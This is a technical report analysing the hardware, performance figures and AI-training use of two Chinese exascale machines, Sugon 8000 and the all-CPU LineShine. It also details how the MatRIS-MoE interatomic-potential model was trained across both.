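The best argument for combining AI and conventional computing in one machine is that some programs constantly switch between them. In MatPL, a program for simulating materials, a neural network predicts the forces on atoms and conventional code then moves the atoms. Splitting this work between two machines would mean sending data back and forth at every time step. Over 40% of the applications on Sugon 8000 need both kinds of computing, according to Bu Jingde, Sugon's chief engineer for high-end computing, cited in Zhao Guangli's *国之重器！它“大尺度”支撑起十大世界级科研应用* (2026).

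The price is silicon area. A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. FP64 numbers have 53 significant binary digits (52 stored and one implied), while FP16 numbers have 11 and BF16 numbers have 8:

53² ÷ 11² ≈ 23

53² ÷ 8² ≈ 44

One FP64 multiplier therefore takes up about as much space as 23 FP16 multipliers or 44 BF16 ones. Designers can use some of this space for FP16 by building the large multiplier from small ones. Sixteen 14-bit multipliers can work together on one FP64 product or separately on 16 FP16 products. But each is about 60% larger than an FP16 multiplier needs to be, and the chip needs extra wiring to switch between the two uses.

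Overall speed falls less than these ratios suggest, because multipliers share the chip with adders, memory and wiring. Separate FP64 units would sit idle during most training. If they took up a quarter of the area for arithmetic, an AI-only chip of the same size could use that space to train up to a third faster, provided its memory could keep up. Nvidia made this choice with the B300, which has almost no FP64 hardware.

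Outsiders can roughly estimate how the speed of Sugon's card differs between number formats. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.048 EFLOP/s in FP32 on about 45,000 GPU-type accelerators, or 35.5% of peak. That implies a peak of about 65 TFLOP/s per card in FP32. The machine was very probably Sugon 8000, and one co-author shares a name with Sugon's Bu Jingde.

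Nvidia's H100 has a similar FP32 peak of 67 TFLOP/s. If scaleX uses the same cards and its 490 TFLOP/s is a 16-bit figure, Sugon's card has about half the H100's FP16 speed. If it is an 8-bit figure, the fraction is probably closer to a quarter. Either way, the card is relatively stronger at FP32 than at the formats that matter most for language models, as expected of a chip for both markets. Chinese manufacturing limits may also explain some of the difference.

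### The National Supercomputing Internet

The National Supercomputing Internet went online in April 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology promoted it as a way to get more use out of existing computers. Cao Zhennan of the National Research Center for High-Performance Computers, also a Sugon vice-president, compared it to the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. Supercomputing centres and other operators offer computing time on the site, which also sells software and access to trained models.

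People's Daily puts the combined pool at more than 3.5 million CPU cores and 250,000 accelerator cards. If that total includes Sugon 8000, the machine supplies about 40% of the cards. The platform had more than 1.4 million users by July 2026, up from just over a million at the end of 2025. New users get storage, 10 million tokens of model use, and 200 card-hours, enough to run an eight-card server for 25 hours.

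Little has been published about how the platform chooses a site for each job. In *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026), the economist Liu Gang says that resources within Sugon 8000 are matched to the needs of each task. The platform cannot combine its 250,000 cards into one training cluster because the long-distance links between sites are too slow. It is useful to a model developer for finding one site with enough suitable cards.

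Most jobs are much smaller than that. People's Daily reports that Sugon 8000 was fully loaded in its first week and processed more than 150,000 jobs a day. With 100,000 cards running for 24 hours, the average job used at most:

2,400,000 card-hours ÷ 150,000 jobs = 16 card-hours

On the busiest day, with over 500,000 jobs, the average was below five. There could still be a few large runs among them, but the figures fit a service for thousands of researchers better than a machine reserved for one big model.

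In February, Cao said that the core node alone had a fifth to a quarter of China's total computing power in 2025, which does not fit the official statistics. At 490 TFLOP/s each, the roughly 30,000 cards then installed would have had a peak of about 15 EFLOP/s, or 2% of the AI computing capacity that the government's figures imply for June 2025. Even the full machine would have about 6%. Cao may have meant only scientific supercomputers.

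### What has run on Sugon 8000

By October, Sugon and its partners had optimised more than 300 applications for the machine, and over 20 had run on all of it, according to Wang and Ma. The table separates simulation from training:

| Work | Type | Reported scale | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCV weather model | Simulation | 10-day global forecast at 5 km in under an hour | Sugon and the national weather agency |
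| Rocket exhaust | Simulation | 6.77 trillion cells | Sugon |
| Digital brain | Simulation | 86 billion neurons | Fudan University |
| MatPL | Simulation using a trained network | 3.6 trillion atoms | Sugon |
| Iron-molybdenum cofactor | Chemistry that trains a specialised network | 45,000 cards | Trade press |
| MatRIS-MoE | Training a model of atomic forces | 11.5 billion parameters, about 45,000 cards | Research paper |
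| Unnamed language and world models | Full pretraining | About 10,000 cards | Sugon |

The weather results are among the best supported, because a user of the machine took part in the announcement. Xinhua's *China's AI supercluster completes 10-day global forecast in under an hour* (2026) also explains that a finer grid makes processors exchange more data and write larger results to storage, so extra cards may not speed up the forecast in proportion.

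Another weather model, SD3, covers the globe at 1.5 km resolution. It ran on 24,576 cards and simulated 205.7 days of weather per day of computing, according to Zhao Guangli's *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026). At that speed, a 10-day forecast takes about 70 minutes. Both models calculate the weather from physical equations, so their results provide little evidence about language-model training.

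The chemistry project is closer to AI. It won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award for work on supercomputers. The team studied the cluster of iron, molybdenum and other atoms that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen into ammonia. As in the earlier Sunway project, the team trained a neural network to describe the possible arrangements of electrons. The calculation covered 113 electrons in 76 spatial orbitals, or 152 spin orbitals, compared with 120 spin orbitals on Sunway.

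*中国异构计算何以“顶天立地”？* (2026), a promotional article in the trade publication Zhidongxi, reports 94.9% weak-scaling efficiency in BF16 from one card to 45,000, but does not name the source of the test. The abstract of the paper that won the Gordon Bell Prize, quoted in Swayne (2026), *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, gives measured speeds only for LineShine. It calls the second machine CNIS, which Zhao Guangli's *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026) identifies as Sugon 8000.

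Getting programs to run well still takes a lot of labour. Lu Min (2026) reports in *从“算得快”到“算得准又用得上”* that Sugon assigns dozens of people, sometimes 100 to 200, to help optimise applications. Commercial software is especially hard to move because Sugon cannot see the source code. University teams have the code for their own programs but often lack the computing skills to adapt them.

### Training large models

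Li Bin made the strongest claim about language models. He told Yang Jie in July that leading Chinese developers had fully pretrained new language models and world models (which predict how an environment changes) on the machine, using about 10,000 cards. He did not name the developers or the models.

The claim is plausible. If the 490 TFLOP/s is a 16-bit figure, a 10,240-card block at the 31% utilisation of Alps could do the training computation for Apertus in about seven weeks. If it is an 8-bit figure, the same work would take about twice as long. But no developer appears to have publicly identified a large language model that it trained from scratch on Sugon 8000. Without a technical report, outsiders cannot check the model's size, the amount of training data, the utilisation or the number of failures.

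The best-documented training run is for MatRIS-MoE, which Zhou and colleagues describe. The model is large for its field, but it predicts forces between atoms and trains in FP32, so the run is only indirect evidence of how the machine would perform when training a language model.

Reports that the platform has adapted more than 2,300 open-source models are even weaker evidence, because adapting a model usually means getting a finished one to run on new hardware. At launch, Sugon offered more than 400 models online, and Li estimated that the whole machine could serve 5–10% of China's demand for tokens. The machine suits inference because each request needs only a small group of cards.

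Li said that no large model had yet run on all 100,000 cards, and that using that many would not improve a model's performance much without further work on algorithms.

Batch size is probably one reason. If each copy of a model occupied 64 cards, Sugon 8000 would hold about 1,560 copies. With the Swiss team's batch of 16.8 million tokens, each copy would get fewer than 11,000 tokens per step, little more than one sequence of 8,000 tokens. That is too few to keep a pipeline busy. A much larger batch would give each copy more tokens but make learning less efficient.

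Hardware failures are another problem. At the failure rate China Telecom eventually reached on about 8,000 Ascend chips, a job on 100,000 cards would have a core hardware failure about every eight hours. Sugon says it required each circuit board to be ten times as reliable as those in ordinary computers, but it has not published a failure rate.

Since February, Sugon has been working with model developers on these problems through a joint programme. It has also agreed to build a second 100,000-card system with a Beijing institute for AI in science (北京科学智能研究院). The new system will follow the same merged design and is meant for both scientific AI and large models, so language-model developers would again use chips with some silicon reserved for FP64.

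## LineShine, a supercomputer with AI units inside its CPUs

LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, also uses one type of chip for simulation and AI, but that chip is a CPU, the general-purpose processor that other machines pair with accelerators. LineShine kept first place in the November 2026 TOP500 list with its June Linpack score of 2.198 EFLOP/s, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University led the design team. The fullest public description is *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) by Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500 list. He says hardware development began in 2023.

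### The LX2 processor and its matrix units

Each node has two LX2 processors. An LX2 runs at 1.55 GHz and has 304 Arm cores on two pieces of silicon. The cores form eight clusters of 38. Every core has a matrix unit and a vector unit that works on eight FP64 numbers at a time.

Given two lists of eight numbers, the vector unit multiplies them term by term and gets eight products. The matrix unit computes their outer product, multiplying every number in the first list by every number in the second to get 64 products. For example, the outer product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) is a grid with 3 and 4 in the top row and 6 and 8 in the bottom row. The matrix unit adds the new grid to running totals that stay inside the core.

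A matrix product is a sum of such grids. To multiply matrix A by matrix B, the core takes the first column of A and the first row of B, then the second column and second row, and so on. After the last pair, the totals are the finished 8 × 8 block of the result. Each step loads 16 numbers and performs 64 multiplications and 64 additions, or 128 FLOP, whereas the vector unit gets only 16 FLOP from the same 16 numbers. At one step per cycle, the peak FP64 speed is:

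304 cores × 128 FLOP × 1.55 billion cycles per second = 60.3 TFLOP/s

*Matrix-PIC* (2026), a paper on plasma simulation, puts the matrix unit's peak at about four times that of the vector unit. The ratio is four rather than eight, presumably because a core can start two vector instructions per cycle. A program that doesn't use the matrix units is therefore limited to about 15 TFLOP/s per chip.

Intel and IBM also put matrix units in CPUs, as *CUTEv2* (2026) notes. LineShine is unusual because it has no other accelerators and its CPUs have their own HBM.

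### How this differs from a CPU with a GPU

In most accelerated machines, the CPU runs the control code and sends work to a GPU that has separate memory. The link between the CPU and GPU is much slower than the GPU's own memory. On the GPU-type machine that Zhou and colleagues used, very probably Sugon 8000, the link carries 64 GB/s, so copying 32 GB takes half a second. The accelerator's memory delivers 1,800 GB/s.

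An LX2 core can calculate part of a weather grid with its vector unit and then run a neural network on the result with its matrix unit, without sending the data to another chip. The designers call this "Online Acceleration". Xinhua's *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026) contrasts it with the data-transfer overhead, complex programming and underused hardware of the CPU–GPU approach.

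Programmers still have to think about where data is. An LX2 has 32 GB of HBM, which delivers 4 TB/s, and 256 GB of ordinary DDR memory, which delivers about 250 GB/s. The HBM is divided into eight 4 GB portions, one per cluster. Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* reports that the HBM's speed depends heavily on whether a core uses its nearest portion. The HBM can serve as an automatic cache for the DDR or as a separate memory that the program controls, according to *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026). A dedicated copying engine moves data between the HBM and the DDR while the cores calculate.

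### How fast the whole machine is for AI

The last column below is the published speed of one node multiplied by 22,680, the number of nodes in the Linpack run. The INT8 row counts integer operations.

| Format | One LX2 (trillion operations/s) | One node (trillion operations/s) | Whole machine (10^18 operations/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 | 120.6 | 2.7 |
| FP32 | 120.6 | 241.2 | 5.5 |
| FP16 | 241.2 | 482.4 | 10.9 |
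| INT8 | 960 | 1,920 | 43.5 |

The INT8 figure is the least certain. Dongarra's total of 40.2 does not equal his figure for one node multiplied by his number of nodes. Lockwood (2026) writes in *ISC'26 recap*, his notes on the conference where LineShine debuted, that the machine has no 8-bit support, but his reference page on it lists the same 1,920 per node as Dongarra. Zhou and colleagues, who programmed the machine, also list INT8 among its formats.

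LineShine's FP16 peak of 10.9 EFLOP/s equals that of about 11,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the AI computing capacity that China reported for June 2026. Zhou and colleagues give 470 TFLOP/s in FP16 for each accelerator in their GPU-type machine. If all 100,000 cards in Sugon 8000 are the same as those accelerators, Sugon 8000 has more than four times LineShine's FP16 peak.

LineShine reached 72% of its FP16 peak on HPL-MxP, scoring 7.92 EFLOP/s and ranking fourth. This was a small gain over its Linpack score because the LX2 is only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64.

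Actual training has been less efficient. Tom's Hardware reports that a 6.3-billion-parameter model for compressing satellite data trained at a sustained 1.54 EFLOP/s in BF16 on 20,480 nodes, with a peak of 2.16 EFLOP/s. The sustained speed is about 16% of the nodes' theoretical limit, compared with 22% for BaGuaLu's fastest run and 31% for Apertus on Alps, though the models were very different. At 1.54 EFLOP/s, LineShine would take about 47 days to do the training computation for Apertus, compared with 59 days for the 4,096 GPUs in Alps, so nearly the whole of LineShine was about as fast as 5,000 such GPUs.

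### Memory and network

The LX2 needs far less arithmetic per byte than most training chips to stay busy, provided the data is in HBM:

| Chip and memory | FP16 peak (TFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | FLOP per byte needed to stay busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LX2, data in HBM | 241 | 4,000 | 60 |
| LX2, data in DDR | 241 | 250 | 965 |
| SW26010-Pro | 55 | 307 | 180 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3,350 | 295 |

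At 16 bytes per parameter, 32 GB of HBM holds the training state of only 2 billion parameters, before any activations. One solution is to keep only the 16-bit parameters and gradients in HBM and put the optimiser's data in DDR, which raises the limit to 8 billion. Updating a billion parameters moves about 28 GB, which would take 7 milliseconds in HBM and up to 110 in DDR. The slower update is tolerable if it happens once per step and the copying engine hides part of the delay.

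Careful placement helps on this network, as it does on Sunway's. Each node can send 1.6 terabits per second. Lockwood infers from a diagram Lu showed at the conference that the 128 nodes in a frame (half a cabinet) can all communicate at full speed, but that the network's highest level has less than one-seventh of the bandwidth needed for all nodes to do so.

A frame has about 8 TB of HBM and 66 TB of DDR. A mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters needs 4 TB for parameters and gradients and 12 TB for the optimiser. All its experts could therefore fit in one frame, and tokens would never have to leave the frame, unlike in BaGuaLu's largest model.

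### Why the node counts differ

Papers from the spring and early summer of 2026 put the full machine at 20,480 nodes, including Zhou and colleagues' paper and Chen, Chen and colleagues' *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on brain simulation, gives 22,680.

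The core counts show that both figures describe real configurations. With 608 cores per node, 20,480 nodes have 12.45 million cores, the number Chen and colleagues used, and 22,680 nodes have exactly the 13,789,440 cores in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list. (The figure of 2.45 million cores in Tom's Hardware is a slip for 12.45 million.)

No official explanation for the two published node counts has appeared. A cabinet holds 256 nodes, so 20,480 nodes fill exactly 80 cabinets. The earlier papers therefore probably describe either the machine before its last cabinets were ready or the part open to scientific users. Lockwood counts 184 frames in the network diagram, which would make 23,552 nodes. Some of those may have been left out of the Linpack run as spares. The FP16 peak is 9.9 EFLOP/s with the lower published count and 10.9 EFLOP/s with the higher one, a difference of about 10%.

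### Who made the chip and its memory

Dongarra writes that the processor's manufacturer and fabrication process are "not stated". Others name Huawei with varying confidence:

- Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, calls the chip Huawei's LX2.
- Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, writes that the Shenzhen centre designed it with Huawei, "presumably" with Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon.
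- Tom's Hardware treats a Huawei design, a joint design and a separate state-backed developer as possibilities.

None of them cites a document from Huawei or the centre. The best public evidence of Huawei's role is the software. *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026), a particle physics paper, used Huawei's BiSheng compiler and Hyper MPI communication library on LineShine, and Zhou and colleagues used Huawei's mathematical library. Huawei wrote these tools for its own Arm processors, so their use is consistent with a Huawei chip, but another Arm chip designer could also have adopted them. Huawei's involvement in the software is well supported, and its role in the chip design is likely but unconfirmed.

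It is even less certain which factory made the processor. Morgan thinks it was probably made by SMIC, China's largest foundry. Lockwood notes that the processor combines several pieces of silicon and that some of the manufacturing or assembly may have taken place abroad.

Each processor has eight stacks of HBM, each with 4 GB of capacity and about 500 GB/s of bandwidth. Lockwood infers from these figures that the memory is HBM2e, an older generation, and suggests that the Chinese company CXMT may be the supplier, since it may have begun shipping HBM2e in 2025. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, states that the memory is Chinese but does not name the supplier. The machine needs about 363,000 stacks, which is a large number to have stockpiled from abroad before the US restricted HBM sales in December 2024, but it is possible.

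The silence looks deliberate. Lockwood points out that one paper specifies the memory type of another Chinese machine but describes LineShine's only as "DDR memory". The centre has been on the Entity List since 2021, and any supplier it named could attract American attention. The source of the money is also unclear. According to a New York Times report that Lockwood quotes, people in China told Dongarra that the machine had no government funding, and that this was why its designers felt free to submit it to TOP500.

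### Can CPUs with matrix units replace GPUs?

LineShine appeared during a debate among supercomputer designers. Dongarra, Torsten Hoefler of ETH Zurich and Satoshi Matsuoka of Japan's RIKEN institute argue for such CPUs in "Do We Still Need GPUs?", a series made up of a short paper and a longer companion study. According to Matsuoka's summary, they favour general-purpose processors with built-in matrix units, a small amount of HBM in the package and a larger amount of ordinary memory. He regards LineShine as proof that a country can build this design at full scale. Dongarra writes in his report that LineShine's main advantage is in "AI for science".

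An old objection to matrix units is that most scientific programs have little use for them. *Matrix Engines for High Performance Computing* (2020), by Domke, Vatai and colleagues including Matsuoka, examined whether such units were worth having. Only nine of the 77 benchmarks it covered used dense matrix products, The Next Platform reported. Matsuoka responded at the time that programmers tend to adapt applications to the available hardware.

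LineShine provides some support for that answer. Dongarra reports that rewriting grid calculations as outer products made them up to 4.1 times as fast as the compiler's vector code. But performance varies widely within a single program. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a materials study co-authored by Hoefler, reports 1.31 EFLOP/s in FP64 in one phase but an average of only 0.158 EFLOP/s overall, about 6% of the machine's peak.

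Some neural networks also use the matrix units inefficiently. Chen and colleagues' simulation of magnetic materials runs a small trained network for every atom, which mostly means multiplying a matrix by a single vector. The result has one column, so it fills at most one of the eight columns in the matrix unit's grid. The team processed neighbouring atoms in batches of eight to fill the rest. A language model generating text for one user has the same problem, and serving several users together fills more columns in the same way.

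Training involves many large matrix products, so the dispute there is about speed and energy. Lockwood explains that many GPU threads work together on one matrix product, whereas each LX2 thread fills its own small grid. He expects the LX2 to handle small or oddly shaped matrices better but use more energy per operation, which would make it less suitable for very large transformers. The published peak figures are consistent with the higher energy use. An LX2 draws 690 watts and an H100 up to 700, but the H100 is about four times as fast in FP16. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* concludes from the HPL-MxP result that LineShine is not a world-leading machine for AI training.

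Matsuoka concedes much of this. He describes LineShine as a few years behind on measures that matter for AI and says it is not yet evidence that such machines can run AI models more cheaply. He claims that the approach is viable and improving, and that a country with its own memory supply can escape the global shortage of HBM.

Part of the LX2's disadvantage comes from how its designers used the chip's area. A 512-bit vector holds 32 FP16 numbers, so a full outer product would contain 1,024 multiplications, but the published peak implies only 256 per core per cycle. A later chip with vectors of the same width could in principle have four times the FP16 speed, which would match the H100. The extra multipliers would need more area and power, and how much more would depend on the manufacturing process. So far, LineShine is much stronger evidence for using matrix-equipped CPUs in science than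 for using them to train large models.

### Training or only inference?

In Xinhua's June article, Lei Kai of the Shenzhen Computer Federation lists uses for the machine, including weather and ocean science, engineering, materials, drug discovery, brain science, and "scientific AI and large-model inference". He does not list training large models.

Dongarra reports that LineShine supports both training and inference, and its software includes an attention routine that ran on average 13.6 times as fast as the best earlier version. However, the training runs he describes are scientific. They include the satellite model and models of the forces between atoms, such as MatRIS-MoE. No developer appears to have reported training a large language model on LineShine.

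## The 2026 training of MatRIS-MoE on two exascale machines

In April 2026 Zhou and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described training MatRIS-MoE, a model of the forces between atoms, on 20,480 nodes of LineShine and on a machine they call China's New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). Their paper is the most detailed public account of AI training on the new Chinese machines.

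CNIS has 5,632 nodes, each with two 64-core CPUs and eight GPU-type accelerators, for a total of 45,056 accelerators. Each accelerator has 64 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s and a peak of 470 TFLOP/s in FP16. The table gives peak speeds for the hardware used in the study, calculated from the speeds of single chips:

| Format | CNIS (EFLOP/s) | LineShine, 20,480 nodes (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
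| FP64 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| FP32 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| FP16 | 21.2 | 9.9 |

The team does not name CNIS's builder, but the machine is very probably Sugon 8000. Zhao Guangli based that identification on Sugon's announcements and public market information. CNIS's number of accelerators fits Sugon 8000's size in the spring. Its software also fits, because it is compatible with ROCm, AMD's programming system for GPUs, and Sugon's partner Hygon has used AMD technology. *TokaGLINT* (2026), a paper on simulating fusion reactors, lists nearly identical nodes in another unnamed Chinese machine. If the identification is right, the 490 TFLOP/s per card that Sugon's scaleX figures imply is probably a 16-bit speed.

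### What the model predicts

Chemists often calculate the energy of a group of atoms with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. The computing time for DFT grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the atoms makes the calculation take eight times as long. A neural network trained on DFT results can approximate them in time that grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of such models from Meta, reports that this reduces hours of computation to less than a second.

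MatRIS-MoE takes the position and chemical element of every atom and predicts the total energy. The forces follow from the energy, because they push atoms towards arrangements with lower energy. A simulation program uses the forces to move the atoms a tiny distance and then runs the model again, often millions of times.

The model treats each arrangement of atoms as a graph, with an edge between any two atoms closer than a set distance. Zhou and colleagues' dataset has 473 million arrangements with an average of 7,610 edges each, or 3.6 trillion in total. Most of the computation happens along the edges, so they play much the same role as tokens in a language model.

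Its predecessor, *MatRIS* (2026), had about 10 million parameters and used a form of attention whose cost grows in proportion to the size of the graph. MatRIS-MoE uses standard attention instead. This takes more arithmetic, but the arithmetic consists of dense matrix products, which the hardware handles better. The new model also has experts, and Zhou and colleagues describe three versions:

| Version | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts | Experts chosen per element |
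|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.09 billion | 0.19 billion | 72 | 4 |
| Medium | 2.47 billion | 0.56 billion | 40 | 8 |
| Large | 11.5 billion | 2.89 billion | 72 | 16 |

MatRIS-MoE chooses the experts for each atom by its chemical element. In a language model, the gating network can send a token to different experts after a small change in the input. If this happened in MatRIS-MoE, the predicted energy would jump as an atom moved, and the force at that point would be undefined. An atom's element never changes during a simulation, so its experts stay the same and the energy varies smoothly.

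### Why training needs second derivatives

A single atom on a spring shows the difference from language-model training. Suppose the model's formula for the energy is E = ½kx², where x is the distance from rest and k is the parameter to learn. The force is the negative derivative of the energy with respect to position:

F = −kx

At x = 2 with k = 3, the model predicts a force of −6. If DFT gives −8, the squared error is 4. To improve k, the training program needs to know how the error changes with k:

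2 × (F − F_DFT) × dF/dk = 2 × 2 × (−2) = −8

The negative sign means that a larger k reduces the error, and k = 4 removes it. But F is already a derivative of E, so dF/dk is a second derivative of E, taken first with respect to position and then with respect to the parameter k.

A real model has billions of parameters, but the procedure is the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JanusPipe*, a related paper by several of the same researchers, divide a training step into four phases:

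1. A forward pass predicts the energy.
2. A first backward pass differentiates the energy with respect to the atoms' positions, which gives the forces.
3. A second backward pass works back through the force calculation to find how the parameters affected the error in the forces.
4. A final backward pass does the same for the energy calculation.

The third phase usually takes the longest. Training a language model needs only one forward and one backward pass, because the model's output can be compared directly with the correct token. According to Zhou and colleagues, the extra derivatives double both computation and memory use, because the program has to keep intermediate results from the energy and force calculations until later passes use them.

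A model can avoid second derivatives by predicting forces directly, as a separate output. The forces may then be inconsistent with any single energy, so a long simulation can slowly gain or lose energy that it should conserve. Wood and colleagues combine the two methods by first training UMA to predict forces directly, which is faster, and then fine-tuning it to derive the forces from the energy.

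### How necessary FP32 is

Zhou and colleagues trained in FP32, which they present as a requirement for accurate, stable simulations. Shorter formats can round energies too coarsely. A crystal of 100 atoms might have an energy of about −600 electronvolts (eV). For materials, Wood and colleagues consider an error of 0.01 to 0.02 eV per atom good enough for practical use, which is 1 to 2 eV for this crystal. Near −600 eV, BF16 can only represent energies in steps of 4 eV, while FP32 has steps of 0.00006 eV.

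But mixed precision can avoid this problem by keeping such totals in FP32. Wood and colleagues found that training in BF16 alone made predictions up to 20–50% less accurate, depending on the task, and that finishing training in FP32 recovered the loss. The model in *DPA4* (2026) keeps its geometric calculations and normalisation in FP32. Using BF16 for suitable matrix products changed its energy and force errors by only 1.7% and 2.0%, while training ran 1.43 times as fast and needed 59% less memory.

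Researchers in this field often fix the precision in advance. *Exascale Multi-Task Graph Foundation Models for Imbalanced, Multi-Fidelity Atomistic Data* (2026) instead sets out to measure how BF16, FP32 and FP64 affect the predicted energies and forces. FP32 therefore looks like a cautious choice for MatRIS-MoE rather than a necessity. It sacrificed more potential speed on CNIS, whose accelerators are about seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, than on LineShine, where FP16 is only twice as fast.

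### How Janus divides the work

The team wrote a software framework called Janus to train the model. FP32 training with an optimiser like Adam needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the large version needs 184 GB before any activations, nearly three times the memory of a CNIS accelerator. Janus splits the model across a unit of eight devices, which reduces the requirement to 23 GB per device.

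Each device permanently stores an eighth of every layer's parameters. Just before a layer is needed, the devices exchange their pieces so that each has the whole layer, and afterwards they discard the parts they received. Janus does this in all four phases but combines the gradients only in the last.

Each device handles some of the atoms in an atomic graph and stores intermediate results only for those atoms. When an atom has neighbours on another device, the devices exchange the necessary data.

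The devices temporarily load only the experts that the current batch uses. The program can work out all the routing before the first layer runs, so it counts the work for each expert in advance. It then assigns the experts from busiest to least busy, giving each one to the device with the least work so far. For example, five experts with 9,000, 7,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 tokens would leave two devices with 13,000 and 15,000 tokens.

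Unlike BaGuaLu's SWIPE, which redirected tokens, Janus moves the experts, so balancing the load does not alter the model's calculations.

In the main tests, each group of eight units, with 64 accelerators in total, worked together on a different portion of the batch. The groups then combined their gradients by All-Reduce. CNIS had room for 704 such groups.

Janus does not use pipeline parallelism. An ordinary pipeline would put the energy and force calculations for the same layer on different devices, and the second device would have to repeat work from the first. Wang and colleagues avoid this by folding the pipeline in half so that both calculations for a layer run on the same device. On 32 GPUs, their system was on average 1.51 times as fast as a standard pipeline.

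### Adapting the software to each machine

On CNIS, the team concentrated on communication. Janus splits the gradients into groups and combines each group first within a rack, then between racks. While one group crosses the network, the program can update the parameters for another. Zhou and colleagues also halved the traffic to and from the experts by sending the data in FP16 and converting it back on arrival. Atoms of the same element tend to produce values of similar size, so the program chooses a separate scaling factor for each element, which reduces rounding errors.

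LineShine needed a substitute for a basic GPU feature. A GPU can run several streams, which are separate queues of operations, so one stream can transfer data while another calculates. PyTorch does not offer this on CPUs, and without it the cores would wait for every transfer to finish. The team's solution was to divide each cluster of 38 cores:

| Cores | Job |
|---|---|
| 32 | Calculation |
| 5 | Communication |
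| 1 | Operating system |

The communication cores process their own list of transfers, much like a GPU stream. The drawback is that 16% of the cores do none of the model's arithmetic.

The program also has to move data into HBM, because the large model's 23 GB of training state does not fit there. Each process on LineShine has one cluster of cores, with 4 GB of HBM and 32 GB of DDR. For a matrix product, the chip's copying engine brings both inputs from DDR into HBM, the cores multiply them, and the engine writes the result back. Meanwhile, the engine fetches the data for the next layer.

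Large matrix products do just enough arithmetic to keep the processor busy while the next data arrives. The large model often multiplies rows of 1,920 numbers by a 1,920 × 1,920 matrix. Each row takes 7.4 million FLOP, while reading it and writing the result moves 15,360 bytes, or 480 FLOP per byte. With DDR at about 250 GB/s, an LX2 needs almost exactly that ratio to run at its FP32 peak. Operations that do less arithmetic per byte gain less from the copying, since they finish before the next data arrives. For large transfers, the copying engine achieved up to 1.4 times the bandwidth of copying by the cores.

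### Speed and scaling

The table gives the results for the large model. The step times come from tests on about an eighth of each machine.

| | CNIS | LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed during training (EFLOP/s) | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Share of FP32 peak | 35.5% | 24% |
| Speed over 1,000 steps, including start-up (EFLOP/s) | 0.76 | 1.03 |
| Step time before optimisation | 7.71 s | 40.7 s |
| Step time after optimisation | 2.66 s | 8.14 s |
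| Speed-up | 2.9× | 5.0× |
| Weak-scaling efficiency | 94% | 90% |
| Strong-scaling efficiency | 54% | 51% |

The speeds in the first row, which Zhou and colleagues call "peak performance", are measured speeds that exclude start-up. Start-up took about 18 minutes on CNIS and 24 on LineShine, which matters little in a run of several days unless failures force frequent restarts.

The speed-ups are measured against the team's own unoptimised version of the software. The gain was larger on LineShine partly because that version was slow there, since PyTorch's standard operations made little use of the HBM.

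A utilisation of 35.5% of the FP32 peak is good for such an irregular program, but the same speed is only 5% of CNIS's FP16 peak and 12% of LineShine's, compared with 22% for BaGuaLu's fastest run. LineShine can run much closer to its peak. The chemistry project that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize sustained 1.456 EFLOP/s in FP64 on the same number of nodes, or 58.9% of peak, according to the announcement reproduced by Swayne.

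Strong scaling was much less efficient than weak scaling. With about eight times as many devices, the number of atoms in each eight-device unit fell from 64 to eight, or one per device. Matrix multiplications became too small to use the hardware well, and All-Reduce had to combine gradients from more copies.

Strong scaling may have been worse than the table suggests. The measured FLOP/s rose about fourfold, but the number of edges processed per second only about doubled, from 0.80 to 1.63 million on CNIS and from 0.90 to 1.77 million on LineShine. Measured by edges, efficiency would be about a quarter. With a fixed batch, both measures should rise together. One possible explanation for the gap is that dividing the graphs so finely makes devices repeat one another's calculations.

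### What a complete run would cost

Zhou and colleagues write that 1,000 steps process 30 million samples, or 30,000 per step, but they give maximum batch sizes of about 4,000 on CNIS and 15,000 on LineShine. These figures need checking before they can be used to estimate a training cost.

The paper's count of 2,974 EFLOP (2.974 × 10^21 operations) for 1,000 steps of the large model is more consistent with its reported timings. At 1.048 EFLOP/s, each step on CNIS would take 2.84 seconds. That matches the 2.66 seconds measured on part of the machine, after allowing for the 94% weak-scaling efficiency. Including start-up time gives an average speed of 0.76 EFLOP/s, as reported.

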